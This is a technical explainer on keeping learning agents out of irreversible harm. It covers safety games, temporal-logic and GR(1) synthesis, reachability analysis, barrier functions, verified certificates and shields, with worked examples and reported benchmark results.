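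The graph can be enormous, though, because thirty yes-or-no facts about the environment already give about a billion states. Designers therefore leave out whatever is irrelevant to the harm, such as the temperature and the destination in the drone example, or the log in the database. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

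### Why the agent may do everything else

An agent that avoids the forbidden pairs can choose freely among the remaining actions, since each leads only to safe states. If a policy ever takes a forbidden pair, the environment can respond by moving into D and then force the harm. So the correct policies are exactly those that avoid the forbidden pairs, and no filter could allow more without giving up the worst-case guarantee. There are 25 deterministic, memoryless policies for the two safe states of the database. If the agent starts with both copies, the 16 policies that never delete the backup are correct, and the other 9 can lose everything.

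Safety properties are appealing in large part because a list of forbidden state-action pairs can enforce them, which doesn't work for liveness. Suppose the agent must eventually restore a lost live copy. Waiting one more step never prevents a later restoration, so there is no reason to forbid any particular wait. But an agent that always waits never restores the copy, and a list of forbidden pairs can't allow each wait while ruling out waiting forever.

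Designers who can accept a small risk run a similar backward computation on probabilities instead.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham stated the same problem for control engineers in 1987, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. They describe a plant as an automaton that produces events. A supervisor watches the events and can disable the controllable ones, such as starting a machine, but not the uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The requirement is a set K of acceptable event sequences. Let L be the set of sequences the plant can produce, Σᵤ the uncontrollable events, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. Then K is controllable if

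K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

A requirement is controllable if an uncontrollable event can never turn an acceptable sequence into an unacceptable one. In the database, the agent's actions are controllable and disk failures are not. The requirement that one copy survives is not controllable, because the agent can delete the backup while a live copy remains, which is acceptable, and a disk failure can then destroy that copy. Every requirement has a largest controllable part, since the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. Here, that part consists of the runs in which the agent never deletes the backup, which are the same runs the safety game allows.

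Ramadge and Wonham also require that the supervisor never make it impossible to finish a task. This is weaker than liveness, because it means only that some way of finishing exists. A supervisor that can only disable events cannot force the plant to take that path.

### From a formula to a game

The safety game requires a set of unsafe states, but many requirements concern several steps. Suppose the owner adds that the service must never be down for two steps in a row, written G(¬live → X live). No single state of the database violates this requirement, so we track it with an automaton that runs alongside the world model, as we did for the robot that collects items. The automaton has three states, "up", "down for one step" and "violated", and it never leaves "violated" after entering it.

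A state of the combined model is a pair such as (backup only, down for one step). There are at most twelve such pairs, and a pair is unsafe if the automaton is in "violated" or neither copy exists. The algorithm then proceeds as before.

The new requirement is too strict against the adversarial disk. The first round adds the state in which the service has been down for one step, because the disk can fail again while the agent is restoring the live copy. The second round adds the state with both copies, because a single failure leads from it to the state just added. No safe state remains, so the specification is unrealizable.

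The owner can drop the requirement or assume more about the disk. Suppose the supplier promises that the disk never fails in two consecutive steps, written G(fail → X ¬fail). The combined state must then also record whether the disk has just failed, and after a failure the environment can no longer respond with another one. The agent can therefore restore the live copy in the next step, so the specification becomes realizable. But the list of forbidden pairs grows, because after a failure every action except restoring would leave the service down for a second step.

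The automaton for a safety formula needs only a "violated" state, but the automaton for a liveness formula needs a different rule. In a parity automaton, each state has a number, and a run is correct if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For GF live, which requires the live copy to exist infinitely often, states with a live copy could have the number 2 and all others the number 1. The agent then has to win a parity game on the combined graph, which is harder to solve than a safety game.

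### Why full temporal logic is so expensive

The two exponentials in the size of a deterministic automaton have different causes. The first arises because the automaton has to record which parts of the formula still have to come true, and n parts can combine in about 2ⁿ ways. An automaton of this size may still have to guess what happens later, such as which of two alternatives will hold, and an agent cannot act on a guess about the future. A deterministic automaton avoids guessing by tracking all the guesses that are still possible, which adds the second exponential because a set of 2ⁿ states has 2^(2ⁿ) subsets.

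Some specifications need this much memory. Suppose the environment sends any number of n-bit codes, then a marker and one last code, and the agent must answer whether the last code occurred before. A fairly short formula can express this requirement, but the agent has to remember which codes it has received. With n = 5, there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion possible sets of them. Synthesis from linear temporal logic is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time on some formulas.

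Solvers avoid this by building only the part of the automaton they need. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a tool that alternates between extending the automaton and checking whether the part built so far already decides the game. The tool uses a machine-learning model to predict where to extend the automaton next. Unusually for a learned component, the model needs no guarantee of its own. A bad prediction slows the tool down but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

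### What GR(1) gives up

Another way to reduce the cost is to restrict what engineers may write. The most widely used restriction is Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give its general form:

(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF Jᵉᵢ) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ GF Jˢⱼ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees the system must provide. Each side has a condition θ on the start, a rule ρ that relates each step to the next, and conditions J that must hold infinitely often. For the database, the assumption could be GF ¬fail, meaning that the disk works infinitely often, and the guarantees could be G(live ∨ backup) and GF live. An agent that keeps its backup and tries to restore the live copy whenever it is missing satisfies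 both guarantees, even though it can't guarantee a deadline for the restoration.

GR(1) restricts how engineers can nest temporal operators, and it has no direct way to require that something eventually becomes true and stays true. If a requirement depends on the past, the engineer usually has to add variables that record it, as the automaton for the two-step outage did. In return, a solver can work directly on the states that the variables define, without building and determinising an automaton for an arbitrary formula, and its running time is polynomial in the number of states. The resulting policy cycles through the recurring goals in order, so apart from the variables it only has to remember which goal it is pursuing. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so GR(1) does not help with a world model that is already too large.

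### How much current solvers can do

The 2014 competition between synthesis tools became an annual event, SYNTCOMP. In 2025, its temporal-logic synthesis track had 1,586 specifications, and tools were limited to 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. Spot's *ltlsynt* won by solving 1,297, and SemML solved 1,295. The programme of SYNT (2026), a workshop on synthesis, scheduled the 2026 results for 25 July.

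A success rate of 82% sounds better than it is, because the specifications vary so much in difficulty. Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on 1,585 of the 2025 specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes. All four tools solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. Only the remaining 533 really distinguish the tools:

| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Solved the circuit-building task |
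|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| *ltlsynt* | 1,319 | 1,213 |

The SemML developers made these measurements themselves. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version of the tool. That version won the 2024 competition for deciding whether a controller exists, which Strix had dominated for years. In 2025 the same version came second, when new specifications triggered a crash that its developers call trivial to fix.

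General-purpose language models now solve more of these problems than the specialised tools. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues gave each specification to a language model and asked for a circuit written in Verilog, a common hardware description language. To claim that no such circuit existed, the model had to write a strategy for the environment that proved this. A model checker then verified the answer or returned a counterexample, and the language model could try again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1,193 to 1,355. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 when it answered without reasoning first.

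The models likely succeed in part because they can write short programs, while a game solver may have to handle a huge graph. For example, one specification describes a detector that waits until all 27 clients have reported. The circuit needs 27 bits of memory, one per client. A Verilog program can describe it in about a dozen lines, but a graph with one node for each state of that memory would have about 134 million nodes.

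Once the model checker accepts one of these circuits, the circuit has a proof of correctness, as a synthesised circuit does, even though it is not correct by construction. The comparison is weaker evidence about cost and new problems, because the models ran on their most expensive reasoning settings and may have seen the public benchmarks in training, although Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments. The method also gives weaker results for designs that must work for any number of clients. Verifying such designs is undecidable in general, so the checker verified them only for particular numbers of clients.

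These scores matter less than they might seem to for a designer who wants to prohibit irreversible harm, because each solver or language model returns one correct controller, while a list of forbidden pairs has to separate all correct policies from all incorrect ones. For a safety property, the backward search computes such a list directly, and the size of the world model is usually a bigger obstacle than the formula.

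### Specifications with numbers

Everything so far uses yes-or-no variables, but requirements often mention quantities. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow comparisons between numbers in place of yes-or-no variables. In their main example, the environment picks an integer x at every step, the agent answers with an integer y, and two rules always apply:

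- if x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step;
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

Always answering 10 satisfies both. Suppose a learned controller receives 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four answers are fine. At the fifth step, the answer must be above 9 because of the earlier 5 and at most 10 because of the current 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer in that range.

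There are infinitely many integers, so no program can list all the states. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each comparison with a yes-or-no variable and add a formula that records which combinations are possible. For instance, if x is at least 10, y cannot be both at most 9 and greater than x. Only three cases of x matter: 10 or more, exactly 9, and less than 9. For every x within a case, the agent can make the same combinations of comparisons true. The resulting formula is realizable exactly when the original is, so an ordinary solver can work on it instead. While the system runs, a second solver finds a number that fits the chosen combination.

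They propose two kinds of shield. One contains a single synthesised controller and overrides any answer that makes different comparisons true than the controller's choice does, even if that answer is allowed. The other uses the whole safe set and intervenes only when necessary, for the same reason that the safety game gives the most permissive policy.

The method requires a theory in which an algorithm can decide certain formulas with quantifiers, and it only allows comparisons between values from the same step. It therefore cannot track a running total, such as the number of records lost so far, because the rule "the new total is the old total plus one" connects two steps. Other methods handle such rules by repeatedly calling an ordinary temporal-logic solver on successively refined abstractions, which is one reason Křetínský and colleagues want faster solvers. Systems whose physical state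 changes continuously require different mathematics.

### When an assumption fails

If the environment breaks an assumption, a GR(1) specification no longer requires anything of the agent. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a mine pump that must run after the water has been high, to prevent flooding, and must be off after methane has appeared, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no defined behaviour.

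RepairRL pauses the agent when it detects a broken assumption. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a GR(1) solver checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are not, the solver produces a strategy the environment could use to stop the agent from meeting them, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees too. The solver then computes a new shield. For the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane.

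Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine where it could fail. Success means satisfying the repaired guarantees, and rewards closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
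| Learning agent, unrepaired shield for both rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, RepairRL | 100% | −765 |

Two standard methods that train agents to keep expected costs low succeeded in about 1% of tests, although both had succeeded in training. The repaired shield overrode the agent in 19% of steps, compared with 40% for the unrepaired one, and safety reduced the reward only modestly. The fixed controller built from the repaired specification was just as reliable, but it earned much less because it could not adapt its choices to the reward.

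The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must not run out of oxygen. The original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the tests it fell twice as fast below a certain level. Shields computed from the wrong rate failed. RepairRL corrected the rate, kept the oxygen guarantee, and dropped a requirement to reach a diver only when the submarine could no longer meet it safely. The cost-based methods also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but earned much less reward because they had learned to be very cautious.

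The repaired specification is always realizable, but it may guarantee less than the original. In the mine example, it no longer requires pumping when the water is high and methane is present, so the mine may flood. The owner may well prefer a flood to an explosion, but people should make that decision before deployment. A designer could also specify that repairs may not weaken certain guarantees.

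Repair also starts only after an assumption has failed, which may be too late. Suppose the database's designer assumes that the disk never fails in two consecutive steps. If it does, the service stays down for longer than promised, and the repair can relax that promise. The data are still there, because the ban on deleting the backup did not depend on this assumption. If the designer assumes instead that the disk never fails at all, a live copy without a backup counts as safe, and the agent may delete the backup. The first disk failure destroys the last copy in the same step that reveals the mistake. A designer should therefore derive the ban on permanent loss from as few assumptions as possible, and use optimistic ones only for requirements whose violation somebody can repair.

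## Safe sets and certificates for continuous systems

The backward search handles states one at a time, so it never finishes when a state includes a position, a speed or a voltage, which can take infinitely many values. Rounding these values to a grid gives a finite model, but a proof about that model applies to the real system only if someone also bounds what can happen between the grid points. Control engineers usually describe the safe set by an inequality instead. One inequality can separate infinitely many safe states from infinitely many dangerous ones, and engineers can then use algebra or calculus to prove that no permitted action takes the system across the boundary.

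### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and drives straight towards it at v metres per second. Full braking slows it by b = 5 m/s², so it stops after v²/2b metres. The safe set is therefore

d ≥ v²/2b

At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is only 39 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

The forbidden pairs lie just inside the safe set. Suppose the controller chooses every T = 0.5 seconds whether to brake, coast or accelerate at a = 2 m/s². If it accelerates, the car will be closer and faster at the next choice and must still be able to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if

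d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

Setting a to zero gives the condition for coasting.

| Speed | Safe set begins at | Coasting allowed from | Accelerating allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 17.35 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 54.35 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 111.35 m |

At 20 m/s and 45 metres, the controller has to brake. Coasting is the car's version of waiting, and here it is forbidden.

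The proof uses the quantity d − v²/2b, the distance that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop. During full braking this quantity stays constant, because the car loses v metres per second and its braking distance shrinks at the same rate. A braking car therefore never leaves the safe set. The conditions for coasting and accelerating ensure that the quantity is still non-negative when the half second ends, and because it only falls during that time, it is non-negative throughout. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track.

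The car's formula is short because its physics is simple. For an aircraft in gusty wind, engineers may have to compute the safe set numerically or have a program learn an approximation.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a function m(x) that measures how far state x is from harm and is negative once harm has occurred. For the car, m is the distance to the wall. The method computes a value function:

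V(x) = the smallest margin m that ever occurs after x, if the controller acts as well as possible and the environment as badly as possible

The safe set is the set of states in which V is not negative. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, equates this set with the viability kernel of control theory. For the car, V = d − v²/2b. At 20 m/s, V is 10 when the car is 50 metres from the wall, because it can stop with 10 metres left, and −10 when it is 30 metres away.

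A solver obtains V by working backwards from the end of a time horizon. At the end, V equals m. At earlier times, V satisfies

min { ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), m(x) − V } = 0

where f gives the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance w. The first term carries values back along the system's motion, and the second keeps V from exceeding the current margin. If the horizon is too short, the result is too optimistic. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s still has 2.5 metres left after one second of full braking, so a one-second horizon counts it as safe. With a four-second horizon, long enough for a full stop, V is −20. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) describes extending the horizon until the result converges to the largest set in which the controller can stay forever.

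The disturbance is the opponent in the safety game. If a slope or a tailwind can accelerate the car towards the wall by up to 1 m/s², only 4 m/s² of deceleration is certain, so the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed bound, so a stronger gust can still cause a crash.

The main obstacle is that standard solvers store V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, five need ten billion and six need a trillion. At eight bytes per point, five variables take up 80 gigabytes and six take up 8 terabytes. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables, and the 2026 dissertation still describes exponential growth as the barrier. Better hardware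 helps little, since adding one variable takes a hundred times more memory. A basic model of a drone has twelve variables, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change.

When a system consists of parts that don't influence each other, Chen and Tomlin avoid the large grid by solving each part separately and reconstructing the exact solution for the whole. If a drone's three axes were independent, three grids of 10,000 points could replace one of a trillion, but tilting a real drone affects several axes at once. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates V. An error near V = 0 can make a dangerous state look safe, so the network's output is not a proof without a bound on the error.

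### Control barrier functions

A designer who needs only *some* set in which the agent can stay, and not the largest one, can use a control barrier function. This is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and for which, wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some available input u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) + α·h(x) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that input, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so the state stays in the region where h ≥ 0.

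For the car, h = d − v²/2b works. Its rate of change is −v − vu/b, where u is the acceleration, so with α = 1 the inequality becomes u ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 10 m/s², more than the car can reach |
| 68 m | 28 | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

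A filter can enforce these limits on any controller. If a learned controller always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter allows it down to 68 metres, then reduces the acceleration step by step and finally applies the brakes. When there are several inputs, the filter chooses the permitted combination closest to the proposed one. For most vehicles the inequality is linear in the inputs, so this is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times per second.

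In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) correct a learner's actions in this way throughout training, and also use barrier functions to enforce deadlines. Suppose a drone must reach a moving charger within 100 seconds. The charger is 300 metres away and moves at up to 3 m/s, so in the worst case the drone has to fly 600 metres. The drone flies at 10 m/s and wind can slow it by 2 m/s, so it needs at most 75 seconds. The barrier function is the spare time, here 25 seconds. The drone can explore while it has spare time, and the filter sends it to the charger before that time runs out. Yüksel and colleagues assume that the drone and the charger can change direction instantly, and leave a full analysis of more realistic motion to later work.

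Obvious candidates for h often fail. The distance d alone is not a barrier function for the car, because its rate of change is −v whatever the driver does with the pedals at that moment. A designer can also overestimate the brakes. If rain reduces the maximum deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², no available input satisfies the inequality on the boundary, so the filter has no permitted action to return.

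The theorem also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With α = 10, the filter would let a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerate until it was 42.8 metres from the wall. If the controller decided only every half second, the car could start to accelerate at 43 metres and be 32.75 metres from the wall at the next decision, travelling at 21 m/s and needing 44.1 metres to stop. A smaller α leaves more room for delays but restricts the agent earlier.

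There is no general method for finding h. Sum-of-squares programming, one established method, generally requires the dynamics and h to be polynomials. Affine functions, whose boundaries are straight lines or planes, are easy to compute, but according to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), they have to be overly conservative to be safe. For a car that never exceeds 30 m/s, the best affine rule is d ≥ 6v, which requires 60 metres at 10 m/s, six times the actual braking distance.

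### Certificates that a neural network learns

A neural network can represent much more complicated boundaries. The designer trains it to output h(x), with a penalty wherever a sampled state violates the conditions for a barrier function. A low penalty on the samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold between them, so a separate checker has to examine the whole state space. The designer adds any violation the checker finds to the training data, as in the loop that Seshia and colleagues proposed for learned components.

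Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, concentrate on the checker, which is the bottleneck. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. In each simplex, compute linear functions that bound the network's output, its gradient and the system's dynamics from above and below.
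3. Combine the bounds. If even the pessimistic ones satisfy the conditions, the simplex passes. If even the optimistic ones violate them, the network is not a valid barrier function, and the simplex provides a counterexample.
4. If the bounds are too loose for either conclusion, split the simplex along its longest edge and repeat.

Splitting works because curved functions are closer to straight lines over short intervals. Between v = 10 and v = 20, the tightest pair of parallel lines enclosing v² is 25 units apart vertically. Halving the interval to 10 to 15 reduces the gap to 6.25.

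Vertovec and colleagues certified all six of their test networks. Most had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128. They compared their method with dReal, a solver for logical formulas with nonlinear arithmetic:

| Hidden layers | New method | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
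| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | Not applicable |

Each row is a different control problem. The computer had an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The speed-up is impressive, but these networks are still tiny. The slowest case had one of the smaller networks, so network size alone does not determine the running time. Most of the splitting happens where the conditions barely hold, and a system with more variables has more space to cover.

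This makes a learned certificate for the largest safe set hard to verify. On the boundary of the car's safe set, full braking satisfies the inequality with no margin, so any looseness in the bounds prevents a proof there. A designer can create some margin by assuming slightly weaker brakes, which makes the set slightly smaller.

Barrier functions of this kind prove only that the agent avoids harm. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a certificate for systems with random disturbances, and it also proves that the agent reaches a target. It is a function M(x) ≥ 0 with three properties:

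- M is at most 1 in every initial state.
- M is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever M is below 1/(1 − p), the next step lowers M on average by at least some fixed amount.

The agent then has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without harm. M cannot fall forever without the agent reaching the target, and because M starts at 1 or less and falls on average, it rarely climbs to a high value.

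For example, suppose a robot starts 3 metres from its charger, with a staircase 10 metres from the charger in the same direction. Each step takes the robot a metre towards the charger with probability 0.8 and a metre away from it with probability 0.2. Let M = 3^(i−3), where i is the distance to the charger in metres. M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it on average by 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3, or about 0.87. At the staircase M is 3⁷ = 2,187, so the robot falls with probability at most 1 in 2,187. The true probability is about 1 in 17,000, so the certificate is valid but loose.

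A network can learn M in the same loop of training and checking, with a checker that bounds the average of M over the random disturbance. The bound does not apply if the robot slips more often than it does in the model.

### Proofs with symbols instead of numbers

Theorem proving needs neither a grid nor a network. Differential dynamic logic is a language for hybrid systems, in which a program makes discrete decisions and physical quantities change continuously in between. A typical safety claim has the form

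Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

It means if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physics runs. For the car, Ctrl contains the rules for braking, coasting and accelerating, Plant contains the equations of motion, and Safe is d ≥ 0. The proof uses d ≥ v²/2b as an invariant, a condition that every round preserves. Because a, b and T remain symbols, a single proof covers every car for which they are positive.

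The controller in such a proof leaves open which permitted action to take, so a learning agent can choose. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their version of this idea justified speculative control. A tool derives two checks from the proof. The controller monitor tests whether the proved controller permits an action in the current state, and the model monitor tests whether the last transition agreed with the equations of motion. As long as the transitions agree, the agent may choose only permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches during and after training is safe.

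They tested this in a simulation of a car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Training method | Crashed | Lost the car in front | Followed it properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The agent was proven safe, but it completed its task in under 4% of cases, which was still more often than the unrestricted agent did.

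When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may take any action, including unverified ones. Fulton and Platzer allow this because a proof about the wrong model no longer justifies restricting the agent. In one test, the simulator moved the cars closer together by two units in 5% of steps, which the model did not account for, and 5 starting states led to a crash. When they raised the rate to 50%, there were 41 crashes, or 34 if the agent was also rewarded for returning to states that fit the model.

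When harm is irreversible, the detection of a model mismatch is the wrong time to lift every restriction. As with RepairRL, the loss may already have happened by the time the monitor detects the mismatch. If it has not, a cautious fallback such as full braking will often still help on a road more slippery than modeled, although no proof covers it. Fulton and Platzer later addressed the problem in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by starting with several plausible models and discarding those that contradict the observations, which helps only if one of the models is accurate.

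### Shields that relax as the agent learns

A designer who doesn't know how well the brakes work has to assume the worst, which makes the agent move very slowly. Feng and colleagues keep the unknown quantities in the proof as symbols and let the agent measure them while it runs. In one of their train models, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_low and φ at most φ_high, the train can count on braking at θ_low·b − φ_high. For the car with b = 5, the bounds θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.5 guarantee braking of only 2.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 80 metres from 20 m/s. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the stopping distance falls to about 45 metres. The proof requires that better bounds never turn a safe state into a dangerous one, so it doesn't have to be repeated while the car is driving.

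Measurements are noisy, so every new bound has some probability of being wrong. The designer sets a total risk budget, for example one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. Suppose a sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 m/s² and a bound may have a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. A single measurement then needs a margin of 2.6 m/s², but the average of 25 needs only 0.52 m/s². A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it has no access to their values when it chooses. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones, and the bounds would no longer have the stated reliability. The shield also prevents the agent from reusing a measurement in a later control cycle, which would allow the same kind of selection indirectly.

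Feng and colleagues ran four simulated case studies. In the first, a train carries goods back and forth over the same hill. In the second, it faces a new track in every episode, so they tested it under two combinations of terrain and sensor noise. The third has a robot that must find a bridge over a river at night with a lamp. The fourth is based on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and the agent has to work out whether an approaching aircraft follows the system's rules or might do anything. A fixed shield uses only the initial bounds, and higher returns are better:

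| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in training or in later tests. The adaptive shield also recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed one. At the river, the agent with the fixed shield could not use what its lamp revealed about the bridge, so it never learned to cross.

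The crash counts confirm that the shields work in environments that meet their assumptions, as these simulations were designed to do. For instance, the slope of a track must not change faster than an assumed rate, and the noise must have the assumed distribution. If a real track violates an assumption, the guarantee does not apply. The risk also adds up over episodes. The aircraft study allowed a risk of one in ten million per episode. Episodes lasted at most 40 steps, so 400,000 training steps contained at least 10,000 episodes, with a combined allowed risk of at least one in a thousand.

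The method needs an expert to write the model and find an invariant, and this is the main limit on how far it scales. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove. The proof tool handled 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the other five. While the agent runs, the shield only evaluates short formulas and updates the bounds, which added at most 15% to the training time.

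### Fallback controllers for aircraft

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used formal proofs to build a fallback controller that prevents collisions. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe a Simplex-like arrangement in which the fallback takes over from the main controller when only a particular action can still prevent a collision. The team also applied the approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental aircraft inside their test area.

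They found that the two controllers can interfere with each other. Suppose an aircraft's destination lies behind another aircraft. The main controller flies towards the destination, the fallback turns away, and the main controller turns back. This repeats, so the aircraft never arrives. The proof still holds because it covers only collisions. But an aircraft has limited fuel, so a delay that is harmless in a model without fuel can lead to an irreversible loss other than a collision.

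The team therefore next tried to prove the neural network itself safe, so that the aircraft would need only one controller. Kouskoulas and colleagues consider this too difficult in general, because a network can respond to its continuous inputs in complicated ways. They proved small networks safe, including one trained to avoid other aircraft, partly by reducing the range of inputs they had to check. Such a proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so a network that keeps learning in flight would need a new proof after every update.

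## Shields that enforce the safe set on a learning agent

A proof about a shield, unlike one about a neural network, stays valid while the agent learns, because designers compute the shield from the specification and the world model alone. The shield keeps the agent inside the safe set from the first step, even if the agent starts without knowing what is dangerous.

### Before or after the agent's choice

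A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions permitted in the current state, and the agent picks one. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action, then carries out permitted proposals and replaces forbidden ones. For example, if the database has both copies, a pre-shield offers the four actions other than deletion. A post-shield lets the agent propose deletion but carries out a permitted action instead, such as waiting.

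A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take such a list into account. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, several popular algorithms have versions that can, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an already trained agent, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

Both kinds of shield keep the agent from exploring actions that end in disaster, so it often learns faster, especially when rewards are rare. But it never experiences the disasters, which might have helped it understand the task. A post-shield can also slow exploration, because the agent may propose the same forbidden action many times and see only the effect of the substitute. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore let the agent rank several actions. The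 shield carries out the first permitted one, and the agent can learn about several actions in a single step.

Post-shields also create a problem of credit. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the backup, the shield makes it wait instead, and waiting earns a reward of 1. If the agent records this reward only under deletion, it learns nothing about waiting, the action that earned it. The agent should record the reward under waiting, but the designer still has to decide what it records for the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

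- The agent records a penalty, and so learns to avoid deletion without ever having deleted anything.
- The agent records the same reward as for the substitute. It may then go on proposing deletion forever, which is harmless while the shield is there.

Either way, the designer has to keep the shield after training, because even the penalties do not guarantee that the final policy avoids every forbidden action. A pre-shield avoids the credit problem, since the agent always carries out the action it chose. But the agent then learns nothing about deletion, so removing the shield would be just as risky.

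A shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. The environment and the shield together form a new MDP in which the forbidden actions are missing or have the effects of their substitutes. An algorithm that finds the best policy in every MDP also finds it in this one, and the result is the best policy that the shield allows. For this to hold, the agent must know the shield's internal state, if it has one, such as the number of steps since the last outage. The shield must also respond to a given proposal in a given state the same way every time, or at least with fixed probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests loosening a shield as the agent becomes more proficient, but the convergence argument does not cover periods when the rules are changing.

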